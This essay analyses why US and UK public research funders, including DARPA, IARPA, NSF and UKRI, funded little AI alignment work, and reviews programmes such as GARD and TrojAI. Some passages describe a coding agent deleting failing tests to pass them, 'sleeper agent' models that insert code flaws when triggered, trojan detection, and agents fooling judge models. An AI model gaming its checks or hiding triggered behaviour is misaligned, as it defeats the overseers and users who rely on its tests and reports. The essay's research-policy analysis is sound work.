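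The consultation supports part of the account. AAAI wrote that nobody should curtail AI research because of "false perceptions of threat", and the ACM group warned of a backlash that would slow innovation. The ACM group's concern was slightly different, though, because it feared that people would expect too much of AI, use it carelessly and turn against it in disappointment.

Fear of a public backlash probably affected what officials called their programmes more than which problems they left out. It would explain a preference for research on accidents likely to reach the newspapers, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and a reluctance to put the word "superintelligence" on a government programme. But it is a poor explanation for the lack of any programme at all. Officials determined to keep the subject quiet would hardly have published a national plan that discusses machines rewriting themselves,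 and they could have funded work on reward hacking under the name of reliability.

### The plans of 2019 and 2023

The Obama administration left office three months after it published the plan, but the Trump administration kept the paragraph, so the change of administration does not seem to explain why nothing came of it. The council's update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), reprints both sentences word for word, with the same four research tasks. Nearly 50 people and organisations had commented on the old plan, and none asked the government to drop any of its strategies. AAAI (2018) called the plan "a significant document" in its comments.

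The new material in the 2019 safety strategy is mostly about attackers, who can trick a model with altered inputs, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it. The strategy comes closer to alignment in one passage, which calls for ways to evaluate and contain AI that keep pace with its growing capability. It also lists what agencies had done for the safety strategy since 2016, none of which concerned value alignment. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles, IARPA had announced two programmes on AI security and DARPA had announced one, and the Department of Defense had committed itself to leading in "military ethics and AI safety".

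The plan listed security against attacks and value alignment under neighbouring headings, and it had no more authority over one than the other. Within two and a half years, security had three programmes and alignment had none. The plan may not have caused the security programmes, since IARPA and DARPA had their own reasons to worry about enemies tampering with AI. The agencies probably lacked such reasons to fund alignment. Researchers could demonstrate an attack on an existing image classifier, and its military importance was obvious. The paragraph on alignment was about a machine that nobody had built, and the same White House had just said that such machines should have little effect on policy.

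It is harder to establish that no solicitation between 2017 and 2022 took up the paragraph. The 2019 list covers less than three years and may not be complete. For the later years, the Federation of American Scientists' examples include only one programme from before 2023, which was on fairness. Neither source would show a call that mentioned value learning among many eligible topics, but they make it unlikely that any agency ran a whole programme on the four tasks. In March 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was still quoting to the White House the 2016 plan's description of value alignment as "an open research area" (GCRI 2022).

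In May 2023 the council rewrote the safety strategy. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) drops the heading on value alignment and the four research tasks. It replaces them with a short passage on long-term risks, including "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing what people wanted. The plan says these risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research", but it does not specify what kind. A later passage on security mentions the need for ways to measure "goal alignment".

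The new text is franker about the danger than the old paragraph but much vaguer about what to do. It is better in one respect, because it presents specification gaming as a problem in its own right rather than a concern for when machines can rewrite themselves. In September 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, still described claims that superintelligence was imminent as "speculative and technically disputed".

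NSF held the first US funding call dedicated to AI safety in 2023, the same year the list of alignment topics disappeared from the national plan. The list had been there since 2016 without leading to a call, so the wording of the plans probably had little influence on what the agencies chose to fund.

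## What DARPA and IARPA funded instead

Between 2016 and 2019, DARPA and IARPA announced four programmes on whether people can rely on AI systems: Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). None was about alignment, although officials from both agencies had helped write the 2016 plan that made it a priority.

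### One manager, eight questions

Each DARPA programme starts with a manager who wants it. In 2016, according to DARPA's *Our Research*, about 100 managers were running roughly 250 programmes, which lasted three to five years on average. At that rate, DARPA starts about 60 programmes a year and probably started more than 300 between 2017 and 2022. With a budget of roughly $3 billion, the average programme gets $12 million a year. Software research costs less than experimental aircraft, but even a quarter of that average, $3 million, would be three times the best guess for annual public spending on academics who studied the risks of advanced AI.

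A DARPA programme manager must first answer the eight questions in the agency's *Heilmeier Catechism*. Most are about the idea, its risks and its cost, and would have been no harder to answer for alignment research than for any other subject. The two harder questions are "Who cares?" and the one asking for mid-term and final "exams" that will show whether the work has succeeded. No question mentions military use, but at a defence agency the easiest answer to "Who cares?" is a soldier or an intelligence analyst. The exams become milestones. According to the Congressional Research Service, managers set these before a programme begins, and a team's progress towards them helps decide whether it keeps its funding.

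A manager who wants to protect image classifiers from enemy tampering can answer both questions in a sentence. Research on the self-modifying machines in the 2016 plan had no machine to test and no military user waiting for it. Its manager would also have left DARPA, and the agency would have moved the money elsewhere, long before anyone could tell whether the research was useful.

This can't be the whole explanation, because DARPA's research is generally long-term and often in areas where the defence need is unclear at first, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the 1970s the agency paid for research on using telepathy for espionage. ARIA, a British agency built on a similar model, later funded AI safety. The way DARPA recruits its managers may have mattered as much as the questions. Current and former managers find the new ones, and critics worry that this keeps drawing people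 from the same network of researchers. In 2016 that network probably included very few people who worked on alignment.

### Explainable AI

DARPA began planning Explainable AI in 2015 and held a briefing for applicants in August 2016, six weeks after the White House workshop on AI safety. The programme was therefore mostly designed before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning 2016), the slides for that briefing, divided the test problems into data analysis, where an analyst might have to decide whether to follow up a system's recommendation, and autonomy, where an operator has to judge when to rely on an autonomous machine. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, described the aim as AI that its users could understand and "appropriately" trust.

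Eleven teams worked on explainable systems from 2017 to 2021, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some produced heat maps showing which parts of an image had most influenced a decision. Others examined the components of networks to find out what they responded to. The teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people, most of whom took part online without supervision. DARPA had expected that more explainable systems would be less accurate, but the teams found cases in which training a system to explain itself improved its performance. The psychologists described how explanation works but failed to turn their theories into a computational model.

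DARPA had planned to test all the teams on common problems, but later decided that it would learn more from a variety of problems. Evidently, a manager with a promising subject did not need to get the final test right at the outset.

Explanations could help with alignment by exposing a system that pursues the wrong goal. Dan, the radiology developer who replied to Leech, complained that most such research tried only to increase users' trust. That is a little unfair to DARPA, since appropriate trust includes distrusting a bad system. But a user study mainly shows whether an explanation helps people predict or use a system. It is weaker evidence that the explanation accurately describes what happens inside the network, which is what matters if the system might be hiding something.

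The programme's managers knew of fears about superintelligence and counted press speculation about it among the reasons for the interest in explanation in 2015. By 2021 they considered an AI apocalypse a remote prospect.

### Assured Autonomy

In August 2017, Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* reported the launch of a programme on vehicles and other machines that learn. Engineers normally certify such machines before use. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* points out that this assumes the machine will not change afterwards, and that most safety standards also assume a human helps operate it. A drone's certification could become invalid if the drone keeps learning in flight.

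DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional case for safety during design and keep checking and updating it while the machine operates. Testing alone was not enough, because training data cannot cover every situation a vehicle will meet, as Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* notes. Teams therefore worked on mathematical proofs about learned components, monitors for vehicles in operation, and safety arguments that a computer can check. They took their test problems from vehicles of military interest, according to the *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal*, but released the tools for commercial use too.

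This was the closest either agency came to the self-monitoring that the 2016 plan had asked for. Assured Autonomy could help with alignment once designers had stated their goals correctly, but a large part of alignment research is about what to do when they haven't. Engineers can write down most of what they want from an underwater vehicle, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and a monitor can check those requirements. But the written requirement for the coding agent that deletes failing tests was to pass the tests, so a monitor would report no problem.

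### Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception

In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a stop sign so that people could still read it but a self-driving car's vision system classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA (2019) called such attacks an "acute safety challenge" when it launched GARD.

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), shows what an exam looks like in practice. The programme would run for 48 months in three phases, with reviews twice a year. Some teams would develop theory and defences while another built the test bed, and no organisation could do both. The main score for a defence was the share of lost accuracy that it restored:

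(*M* − *P*) ÷ (*N* − *P*)

Here *N* is the system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new defence. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and the defence raises it to 50%, the score is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. The target was 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

A second score divided the same gain, *M* − *P*, by the gain from an existing defence. By the third phase, DARPA wanted new defences to do three times as well as existing ones on images, and 100 times as well on sound and video. The 100-times target makes little sense, because even a perfect defence can only restore all the lost accuracy, which is 100 times as good as an existing defence only if the existing one restores 1% or less. If the existing defence restored 5%, a perfect new one would score 20 and miss the target.

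DARPA was willing to start with a rough measure and to prepare for threats that did not exist yet. Later phases of GARD were to cover simultaneous attacks on several sensors, although the agency acknowledged that nobody had introduced such attacks. GARD also had no immediate military user, because DARPA classed it as basic research and excluded attacks on military systems and work on military datasets. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the agency had eventually passed defences from GARD to a military user, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

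The call did not specify the size of individual awards. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's public products, which are mostly tools for other researchers. Armory is a test bed for trying defences against known attacks, and APRICOT is a dataset of printed patches that confuse object detectors in real scenes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox began outside the programme, and DARPA (2021) hoped to make it a standard library.

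GARD covered only part of robustness research. DARPA excluded "general noise robustness", so a classifier that fails in fog would not have qualified unless someone had exploited the weakness on purpose. The programme was still relevant to alignment. Developers often train an agent with a second model that judges its work, and the agent may find outputs that fool the judge, much as an attacker would. Better defences for the judge would make this reward hacking harder. But GARD tested defences on recognising images, sounds and video, and nobody had to show that a defence could withstand an agent in training.

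### TrojAI

IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model, for example by tampering with its training data, and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from outsiders and cannot see how they were trained.

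Research teams competed in a series of contests to detect trojans in AI models. Government testers, chiefly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained large sets of models, some clean and some with trojans. The teams submitted detection programs, and the testers ran these programs on models the teams had never seen. The contests began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached language models in 2024.

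The two most successful methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

In the April 2024 contest on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from poisoned models perfectly, but every trojan worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the worst detector did little better than guessing. The sample was small, and weaker trojans had made little difference in an earlier contest on question answering, but the result suggests that a perfect score can depend heavily on which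 models the testers choose. Removing a trojan was even harder than detecting one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because a model may keep some of the hidden behaviour after treatment.

The testers also looked for trojans inside 40 language models. They averaged each model's internal activity on prompts that set off the trojan and on prompts that didn't, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, this simple method averaged 0.998 when the model had learned to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

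Of the four programmes, TrojAI has the most to offer alignment research. A model with a trojan passes its tests but misbehaves under conditions the testers did not try, as would a model concealing its aims. Reese and colleagues discuss an experiment that makes this connection explicit, in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" language models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2023 and to put security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the problem.

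TrojAI's methods may not work on a model that develops a hidden aim without anyone planting it. Many of the detectors learned from labelled examples of clean and poisoned models, and nobody has a comparable collection of models that became deceptive by themselves. Such models may also have no single trigger to find. However, the programme also found what its researchers call natural trojans. For example, a clean model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted one. TrojAI's methods can therefore find some flaws that nobody intended.

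### Safety research under another name?

All four programmes count as AI safety research in the broad sense. They dealt with serious failures in systems that people might depend on and produced methods that researchers worried about advanced AI could use. Such a researcher could have joined a TrojAI team and done relevant work without mentioning superintelligence.

These programmes look less like alignment research when applied to the coding agent. GARD dealt with attackers and TrojAI with planted behaviour, but nobody had attacked the agent or planted its habit of deleting tests. An explanation of the agent's behaviour might have revealed the habit, if someone had asked for one and it was accurate. In each programme, researchers mostly took the right behaviour as known, such as the correct label for an image or a vehicle's safety requirements, and tried to make the system keep to it. They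 did not study what happens when a capable system does exactly what its training rewarded and the reward was wrong.

A program manager could have modeled a test for alignment on TrojAI. Testers could have trained game-playing agents under scoring rules with a known flaw, then asked teams to detect which agents had learned to exploit it. In a later phase, the teams could have trained agents that ignored the flaw. This would have been feasible in 2019, when reward hacking was already a familiar problem, and the armed forces have an obvious interest in autonomous machines that don't exploit flaws in their objectives. The need for a test and a user therefore explains the neglect of self-modifying AI well, but not the neglect of reward hacking. More likely, no manager there happened to have both the idea for such a program and the inclination to run it.

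The language has since changed more than the approach. In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues repeatedly describe their work as a contribution to AI safety and mention possible deception by AI agents as a concern. They list the "treacherous turn" as a topic for future research, using a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. But they present large language models as a "security crisis", and most of their advice to organisations is about keeping attackers out by checking where data and models come from and testing models before use. They expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work.

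## How NSF programmes, review panels and timetables treated alignment

DARPA could start an alignment programme only if a manager wanted one. NSF was easier to approach because it took proposals on almost any subject in computing. A researcher at an American university could have applied for money to study alignment in any year before 2023. Research on grant review suggests that such a proposal would have been at a disadvantage, though probably not a large one. If NSF funded very little alignment research, either few people applied or reviewers were much more hostile to alignment than they normally are to unusual ideas.

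### Finding a programme

Suppose a computer scientist decides in June 2019 to try detecting which game-playing agents have learned to exploit a faulty scoring rule, the test that would have suited DARPA or IARPA. They must choose an NSF programme.

Slides from a Computing Community Consortium council meeting (CCC, 2019) list several AI programmes that NSF was starting at the time. These included $21 million with Amazon for research on fairness, $11 million with DARPA for real-time machine learning, and $4.5 million for work on AI and society with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found. One slide includes "Safety, Security, Privacy" in NSF's AI portfolio, but none of the new programmes was about safety.

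All three programmes had an outside partner, so NSF was evidently willing to build a programme around a subject that another organisation cared about, as it did for AI safety in 2023. A foundation worried about alignment could perhaps have proposed the same arrangement in 2019.

A computer scientist proposing alignment research would probably have ended up in the computing directorate's general competition, up against other proposals from the same part of computing. In 2020, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs* gave applicants with medium-sized projects about two weeks to submit, from 28 October to 12 November.

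### The two criteria

NSF reviewers judge every proposal on intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). For both, NSF asks them to consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, how qualified the team is, and whether it has the resources it needs.

The proposal on cheating agents could have met most of these tests. The researcher knows which scoring rules are faulty, so they can easily measure how often a detector catches an agent exploiting one. A proposal on the 2016 plan's value frameworks for self-modifying machines would have struggled here, as at DARPA, because there was no such machine to test.

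NSF's broader impacts criterion gave reviewers no particular reason to prefer projects that made AI safer, even though the main purpose of alignment research is to prevent harm. NSF's examples of broader impacts include science education, public understanding of science, national security, economic competitiveness and the participation of under-represented groups, so a project on faster image recognition could earn credit for running a summer school. The Federation of American Scientists later recommended that NSF treat trustworthiness as part of broader impacts in AI grants and consider asking every applicant for a statement about it.

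Reviewers also seem to have taken the broader impacts criterion less seriously. According to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), the committees that inspect the agency's programmes had repeatedly noted that reviews of broader impacts were less consistent and less rigorous than those of intellectual merit.

### Four reviewers and an officer

In fiscal year 2021, the computing directorate sent 91% of its proposals only to a panel. Panellists write individual reviews, about four per proposal, and then meet to discuss them. Only 7% of computing proposals went to any reviewer outside a panel, compared with 78% in the geosciences. This matters for a small subject because a programme officer who asks for outside reviews can find the two or three people who know it, while a panel has to cover a whole batch of proposals. An officer is unlikely to give a panel seat to an alignment specialist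 for a single application. Applicants can suggest reviewers, but the officer can ignore the suggestions.

The programme officer, who recommends awards after the panel has met, usually has more good proposals than the budget can fund. FABBS (2021), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, reports that in 2019 NSF declined 4,262 proposals with an average rating of "Very Good" or higher. In 2021 it declined nearly 1,500 rated at or above the average for funded proposals, 4.1 out of 5. An officer choosing among equally rated proposals could therefore have funded or declined the alignment proposal based on their own opinion of it, without overruling anybody.

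In fiscal year 2020, when NSF would have decided on this proposal, its computing directorate funded 1,971 of 7,932 proposals, or 25%. Excluding emergency and exploratory grants, which are much easier to get, the rate was about 22%, the same as in 2019, so an ordinary computing proposal on any subject would probably have failed. That 22% is the baseline for judging how much worse an alignment proposal would have done.

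### What reviewers make of new ideas

The best experiment on this, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), took place during an American medical school's competition for research on a disease. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the experimenters measured its novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

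Boudreau and colleagues' main estimate was that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, a large effect given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. The effect came mainly from the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the least novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score. The researchers could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, so they controlled statistically for differences in the applicants' records and the proposals' subjects. They could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less promising.

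An alignment proposal in 2019 would not necessarily have ranked in the top fifth for novelty. Researchers had used the term "reward hacking" since at least 2016, and a project on it would mostly combine familiar terms such as "reinforcement learning" and "evaluation". A proposal on value frameworks for self-modifying machines would have been more likely to rank that high. If computer scientists react to novelty as medical researchers do, they would have penalised mainly the more speculative research about AI takeover.

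The experiment also shows how much depends on luck. Even after Boudreau and colleagues allowed for good proposals and harsh reviewers, individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The average of four independent reviewers would then have a standard error of

1.7 ÷ √4 = 0.85 points.

Panel discussion may reduce that error, or it may only make the reviewers agree. Either way, the computer scientist could have learned very little from a single rejection about what NSF thought of alignment.

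### A panel without specialists

The evidence is mixed on whether a subject suffers when no reviewer works on it. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The most distant reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 to 1.1 points higher than the closest ones did, depending on the statistical model. They attribute this to experts noticing more flaws. On this evidence, a panel of roboticists and vision researchers might have given an alignment proposal a higher score than a panel of alignment researchers would have.

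Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, found favouritism in the review of almost 100,000 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good applicants get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse favouritism with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who had more influence. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation.

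The two studies examined different kinds of review, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Boudreau's reviewers never met and did not know whose work they were reading. Li's reviewers sat on real committees, knew the applicants' names and had often built on their research. NSF review is closer to Li's setting because NSF's reviewers also know who the applicants are.

More important for alignment, Li also found that related reviewers, though biased, were better at telling strong applications from weak ones, and that their knowledge helped more than their bias hurt. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published version, reports that excluding them would lower the quality of the funded research by around 3%. The alignment field was so small in 2019 that a researcher applying for a grant had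 little chance of getting a related reviewer. This may not have hurt the average alignment proposal much, but it probably hurt good ones more, because the panel would have found it hard to tell them from bad ones.

### Crossing fields and changing direction

Some alignment research draws on philosophy, economics or psychology as well as computer science. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, including the failures. Applicants had to describe their project with codes from a list of 1,238 research fields and give each code a percentage. From these, Bromham and colleagues calculated a score *d*, which is 0 for a project in a single field and approaches 1 for an even mix of very distant ones. Their fitted line for the chance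 of success was

1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*)).

That gives 20.5% at *d* = 0, 17.4% at *d* = 0.5 and 14.7% at *d* = 1. The decline appeared in nearly every discipline and remained after controlling for university type and the number of investigators. Unsuitable reviewers could explain it, but so could weaker proposals, since it is hard to do good work in two fields at once. Either way, the project on cheating agents is ordinary computer science and would have a *d* close to 0. A joint project with philosophers might lose three to six percentage points.

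A researcher who moved into alignment from another part of AI faced a different problem. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, followed 103,164 rounds of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015 to see which ones the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
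|---|---|---|
| Work that disrupts earlier research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Results that are either great successes or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work far from the researcher's own past topics | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Work far from what others in the field study | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The third row most closely matches a robustness researcher who takes up alignment. The penalties were larger for new investigators, who made up much of the alignment field. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see rejected first applications, and think the true penalty is larger than the one they measured. However, they also found that novel grants were renewed *more* often, which seems to conflict with Boudreau's experiment. They argue that novelty and risk are different. It may also matter that the researchers they studied had already won a grant and had results to show.

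### The applicant's record

Panels assess people as well as ideas, and they usually judge people by their publications. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) examined how this affects researchers who do unusual work. It tracked citations to about 1.06 million articles from 2001 over 14 years, treating an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had combined. Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most cited 1% in their field than comparable ordinary ones, but were less likely to be among the most cited in the first three years. They also appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of average citations) 18% lower, and their success came mostly from readers in other fields.

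A researcher who took up alignment around 2016, when the term came into use, had a record of about three years by 2019, and novel work looks worse than it is over a period that short. Much early alignment research had also appeared in workshops and blog posts, which a review panel would hardly count.

The same three economists later studied applicants to the ERC, which told its panels not to avoid risk. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), Veugelers, Wang and Stephan found that applicants with highly novel publications were less likely to win a grant, even if they also had highly cited papers. The penalty was greater for those early in their careers. Young applicants who were rejected at the second stage did less novel work afterwards than before. The economists cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned what panels wanted.

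If so, researchers would stop proposing risky work, and some of the bias would never show up in a comparison of accepted and rejected proposals. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private scheme set up during the covid-19 pandemic. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if they did not have to satisfy funding agencies. An alignment researcher could have adapted more simply, by describing the project as work on reliability.

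Agencies also tend to combine reviews by taking the average. *Choose Your Moments* argues that this works against new ideas, which are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose reviewers rate proposals from 1 for "Poor" to 5 for "Excellent". If three reviewers give the alignment proposal a 5 and one gives it a 2, the average is 4.25, which is above the average for funded proposals in 2021. If two give it a 5 and two give it a 2, the average is 3.5, lower than that of a solid proposal that everyone rates 4. So an alignment proposal could be funded despite one reviewer who thought the subject was science fiction, but probably not despite two.

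### Rejections that nobody can count

NSF keeps declined proposals confidential, so nobody outside the agency knows how many were about alignment. Medical research funding is similarly hard to study. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that NIH does not normally let researchers see unfunded applications and destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality.

A simple calculation can still suggest how much the biases above could explain. Suppose researchers had sent NSF *n* alignment proposals, each with a probability *p* of being funded. The chance that NSF would fund none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Without any bias, *p* is 22%. If alignment suffered the largest penalty that Azoulay and Greenblatt found, *p* would fall by about 24%, to roughly 17%.

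| Proposals submitted | Chance of no awards, without bias | Chance of no awards, with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 40% |
| 10 | 8% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 3% |

Fair panels could easily fund none of five proposals, but even panels with the usual bias would be very unlikely to fund none of 20. This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, which they would not be if the same sceptics sat on several panels. It also uses a penalty taken from medical grant renewals, but the penalty would have to be several times larger to explain a lack of awards if there had been many good proposals.

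NSF may well have funded some alignment work under other names. A project that teaches robots to infer what people want could appear under human-robot interaction, and one on faulty rewards under reinforcement learning. The Federation of American Scientists describes a typical robustness project as one that helps vision models learn useful patterns from data instead of spurious ones. An agent may learn the wrong goal for much the same reason, because a spurious pattern earned it rewards in training. A grant for such a project would be an example of the unintended help that Leech had in mind.

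Other public funders' panels were no more welcoming to unusual work. Veugelers and colleagues describe a study of Britain's EPSRC in which new and diverse teams, and those with interdisciplinary members, were less likely to win grants. They also report that scientists inclined towards novel work were more likely to apply to a Swiss scheme for breakthrough research, but less likely to win funding from it. Overall success rates were often lower too. The ERC funded about 10% of applications between 2007 and 2013, and the Australian programme about 15% to 20%.

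### Three years from idea to paper

Even a successful proposal would have taken more than two years to lead to a published paper. The dates below assume that the computer scientist submits in November, that NSF meets its target of deciding within six months, and that a doctoral student starts the following September and needs a year to get results. Conference publication takes most of another year. The last column shows the dates if NSF declines the first version and funds a revised one a year later.

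| Step | Funded at first attempt | Funded at second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | June 2019 | June 2019 |
| Successful proposal submitted | November 2019 | November 2020 |
| Decision | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| Award | June 2020 | June 2021 |
| Student starts | September 2020 | September 2021 |
| First results | September 2021 | September 2022 |
| Publication | Mid-2022 | Mid-2023 |

Even this is a little optimistic, because NSF decided only 68% of proposals within six months in fiscal year 2020 and 61% in fiscal year 2019.

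When the computer scientist had the idea, OpenAI's largest language model was GPT-2. GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, came out in May 2020, the month of the first decision. If the first attempt failed, ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have appeared between the student's first results and the published paper. A project to study the best model of 2019 would have been badly out of date before the student started.

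The delay did less damage to research on general problems. Agents exploited faulty scoring rules in 2019 and language models did so later, so a good method of detecting this might have carried over. AI researchers also often post papers online before a conference accepts them, which would have saved several months, and a grant holder could have switched to newer models mid-project if the budget allowed it. The timetable made an NSF grant a poor way to react to a particular model, but it didn't justify declining to fund alignment at all, since robustness researchers had to wait just as long and NSF funded plenty of them.

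Other public funders were no faster. DARPA's Explainable AI programme took about two years to get from planning to research, and IARPA's TrojAI took about a year to get from announcement to research. Applicants for the EU's collaborative grants must find partners in several countries, which can take months, and may then wait up to a year for an answer.

### Routes around the panel

Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) offered a quicker route to funding because NSF officers can award these small grants without outside review. The computing directorate funded 109 of 166 EAGER proposals (66%) in 2019 and 100 of 104 (96%) in 2020. The rates are high probably because researchers usually consult an officer before applying, and the officer discourages ideas that have no chance.

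EAGER grants were fairly well suited to alignment research in 2019. An applicant needed only one interested officer, much as a DARPA programme needs one interested manager, rather than a panel with the right expertise or a long record of citations. This weakens the case that peer review kept alignment out of NSF. If there were no EAGER grants for alignment either, the cause must have been a lack of interested officers or a lack of applicants.

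Officers may have been cautious too. Before EAGER, NSF had a similar scheme for small exploratory grants, which officers alone decided. Veugelers and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that officers routinely used only a small part of the money available to them, although many of the projects they funded had transformative results. EAGER was also small, accounting for about 5% of the computing directorate's awards in 2019. The number of its computing grants fell from 136 in 2018 to 59 in 2021.

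NSF could award grants much faster when its leaders thought a subject urgent. Its RAPID grants are for research that cannot wait, such as collecting data after a disaster. The computing directorate made four RAPID grants in 2019. In 2020, after NSF asked for proposals on covid-19, the directorate made 157 and the whole agency made 869. So the usual ten months or more from call to award was a choice about how to treat ordinary research. Nobody at NSF seems to have considered alignment an emergency, and in 2019 hardly anyone outside the agency would have asked them to treat it as one.

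Private funders of AI safety were routinely faster than the NSF. They sometimes ask for only two pages and answer within a few months. On that schedule, the computer scientist could have applied in June 2019 and started that autumn, about a year before the student in the first column of the timetable.

### What an application costs

Writing a public grant proposal takes weeks. A study of Australian researchers put the average at 34 working days. Another, of astronomers and psychologists in the United States with federal funding, found that the lead researcher spent 116 hours on a proposal and the co-investigators 55, or 171 hours in all. If computing proposals take about as long, and 22% succeed, each award costs

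171 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 777 hours

of writing, counting the failures. That is about 19 weeks of full-time work. For the roughly 7,700 ordinary proposals that the computing directorate handled in 2020, the total comes to some 650 working years, and more than three-quarters of it went into proposals that NSF declined.

The return on time spent applying was still good. NSF's average research grant in 2021 was worth about $198,000 a year and lasted about three years, for a total of $594,000. That is roughly $760 of research money for each of the 777 hours of writing. The figure is rough, since it combines an NSF-wide average with hours from other fields, and universities take part of each grant for overheads. But it would have to be far too high for applying to be a waste of time for a researcher with ordinary prospects.

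A researcher who could get the same money from a foundation with a two-page letter, however, would save several weeks, start sooner, and not have to explain to an unfamiliar panel why an agent that cheats at a game might matter. The effort of applying is therefore a weak explanation for why academics in general would avoid alignment, but a better one for why those already in touch with private funders might not have applied to NSF.

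## What UK public funders paid for before the AI Safety Institute

In October 2019 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) announced a programme of about £33 million on trustworthy autonomous systems. It was probably the largest British public research programme on AI safety, broadly defined, before the government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most capable models. Very little of the money went to alignment, though researchers could have proposed alignment projects. The British groups that did study the risks of advanced AI relied mostly on charities, which promised them nearly as much as UKRI spent on the whole programme.

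### How an idea got a budget

The programme began as a submission to Big Ideas, a scheme through which EPSRC, the council responsible for computer science, asks academics to suggest ambitious new areas of research. Three times a year, according to EPSRC's *Big Ideas initiative*, a panel of council staff picks submissions to develop, partly by how well they fit EPSRC's strategy and existing ideas. The scheme has no money of its own. Staff help develop the chosen ideas and keep them in a bank, which EPSRC has used to bid for extra government money, but most ideas never lead to a programme.

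Big Ideas favours subjects that already have organised support. Under EPSRC's *Big Ideas submitter guidance* (2020), submitters must show that a research community backs the idea and that it is more than an individual project. EPSRC also wants ideas that will attract "public, industry and government enthusiasm". Autonomous systems had an advantage. EPSRC's 2011 call *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, run with several companies, had offered up to £6 million for research on them, and by 2019 ministers could easily see why driverless cars should be made trustworthy.

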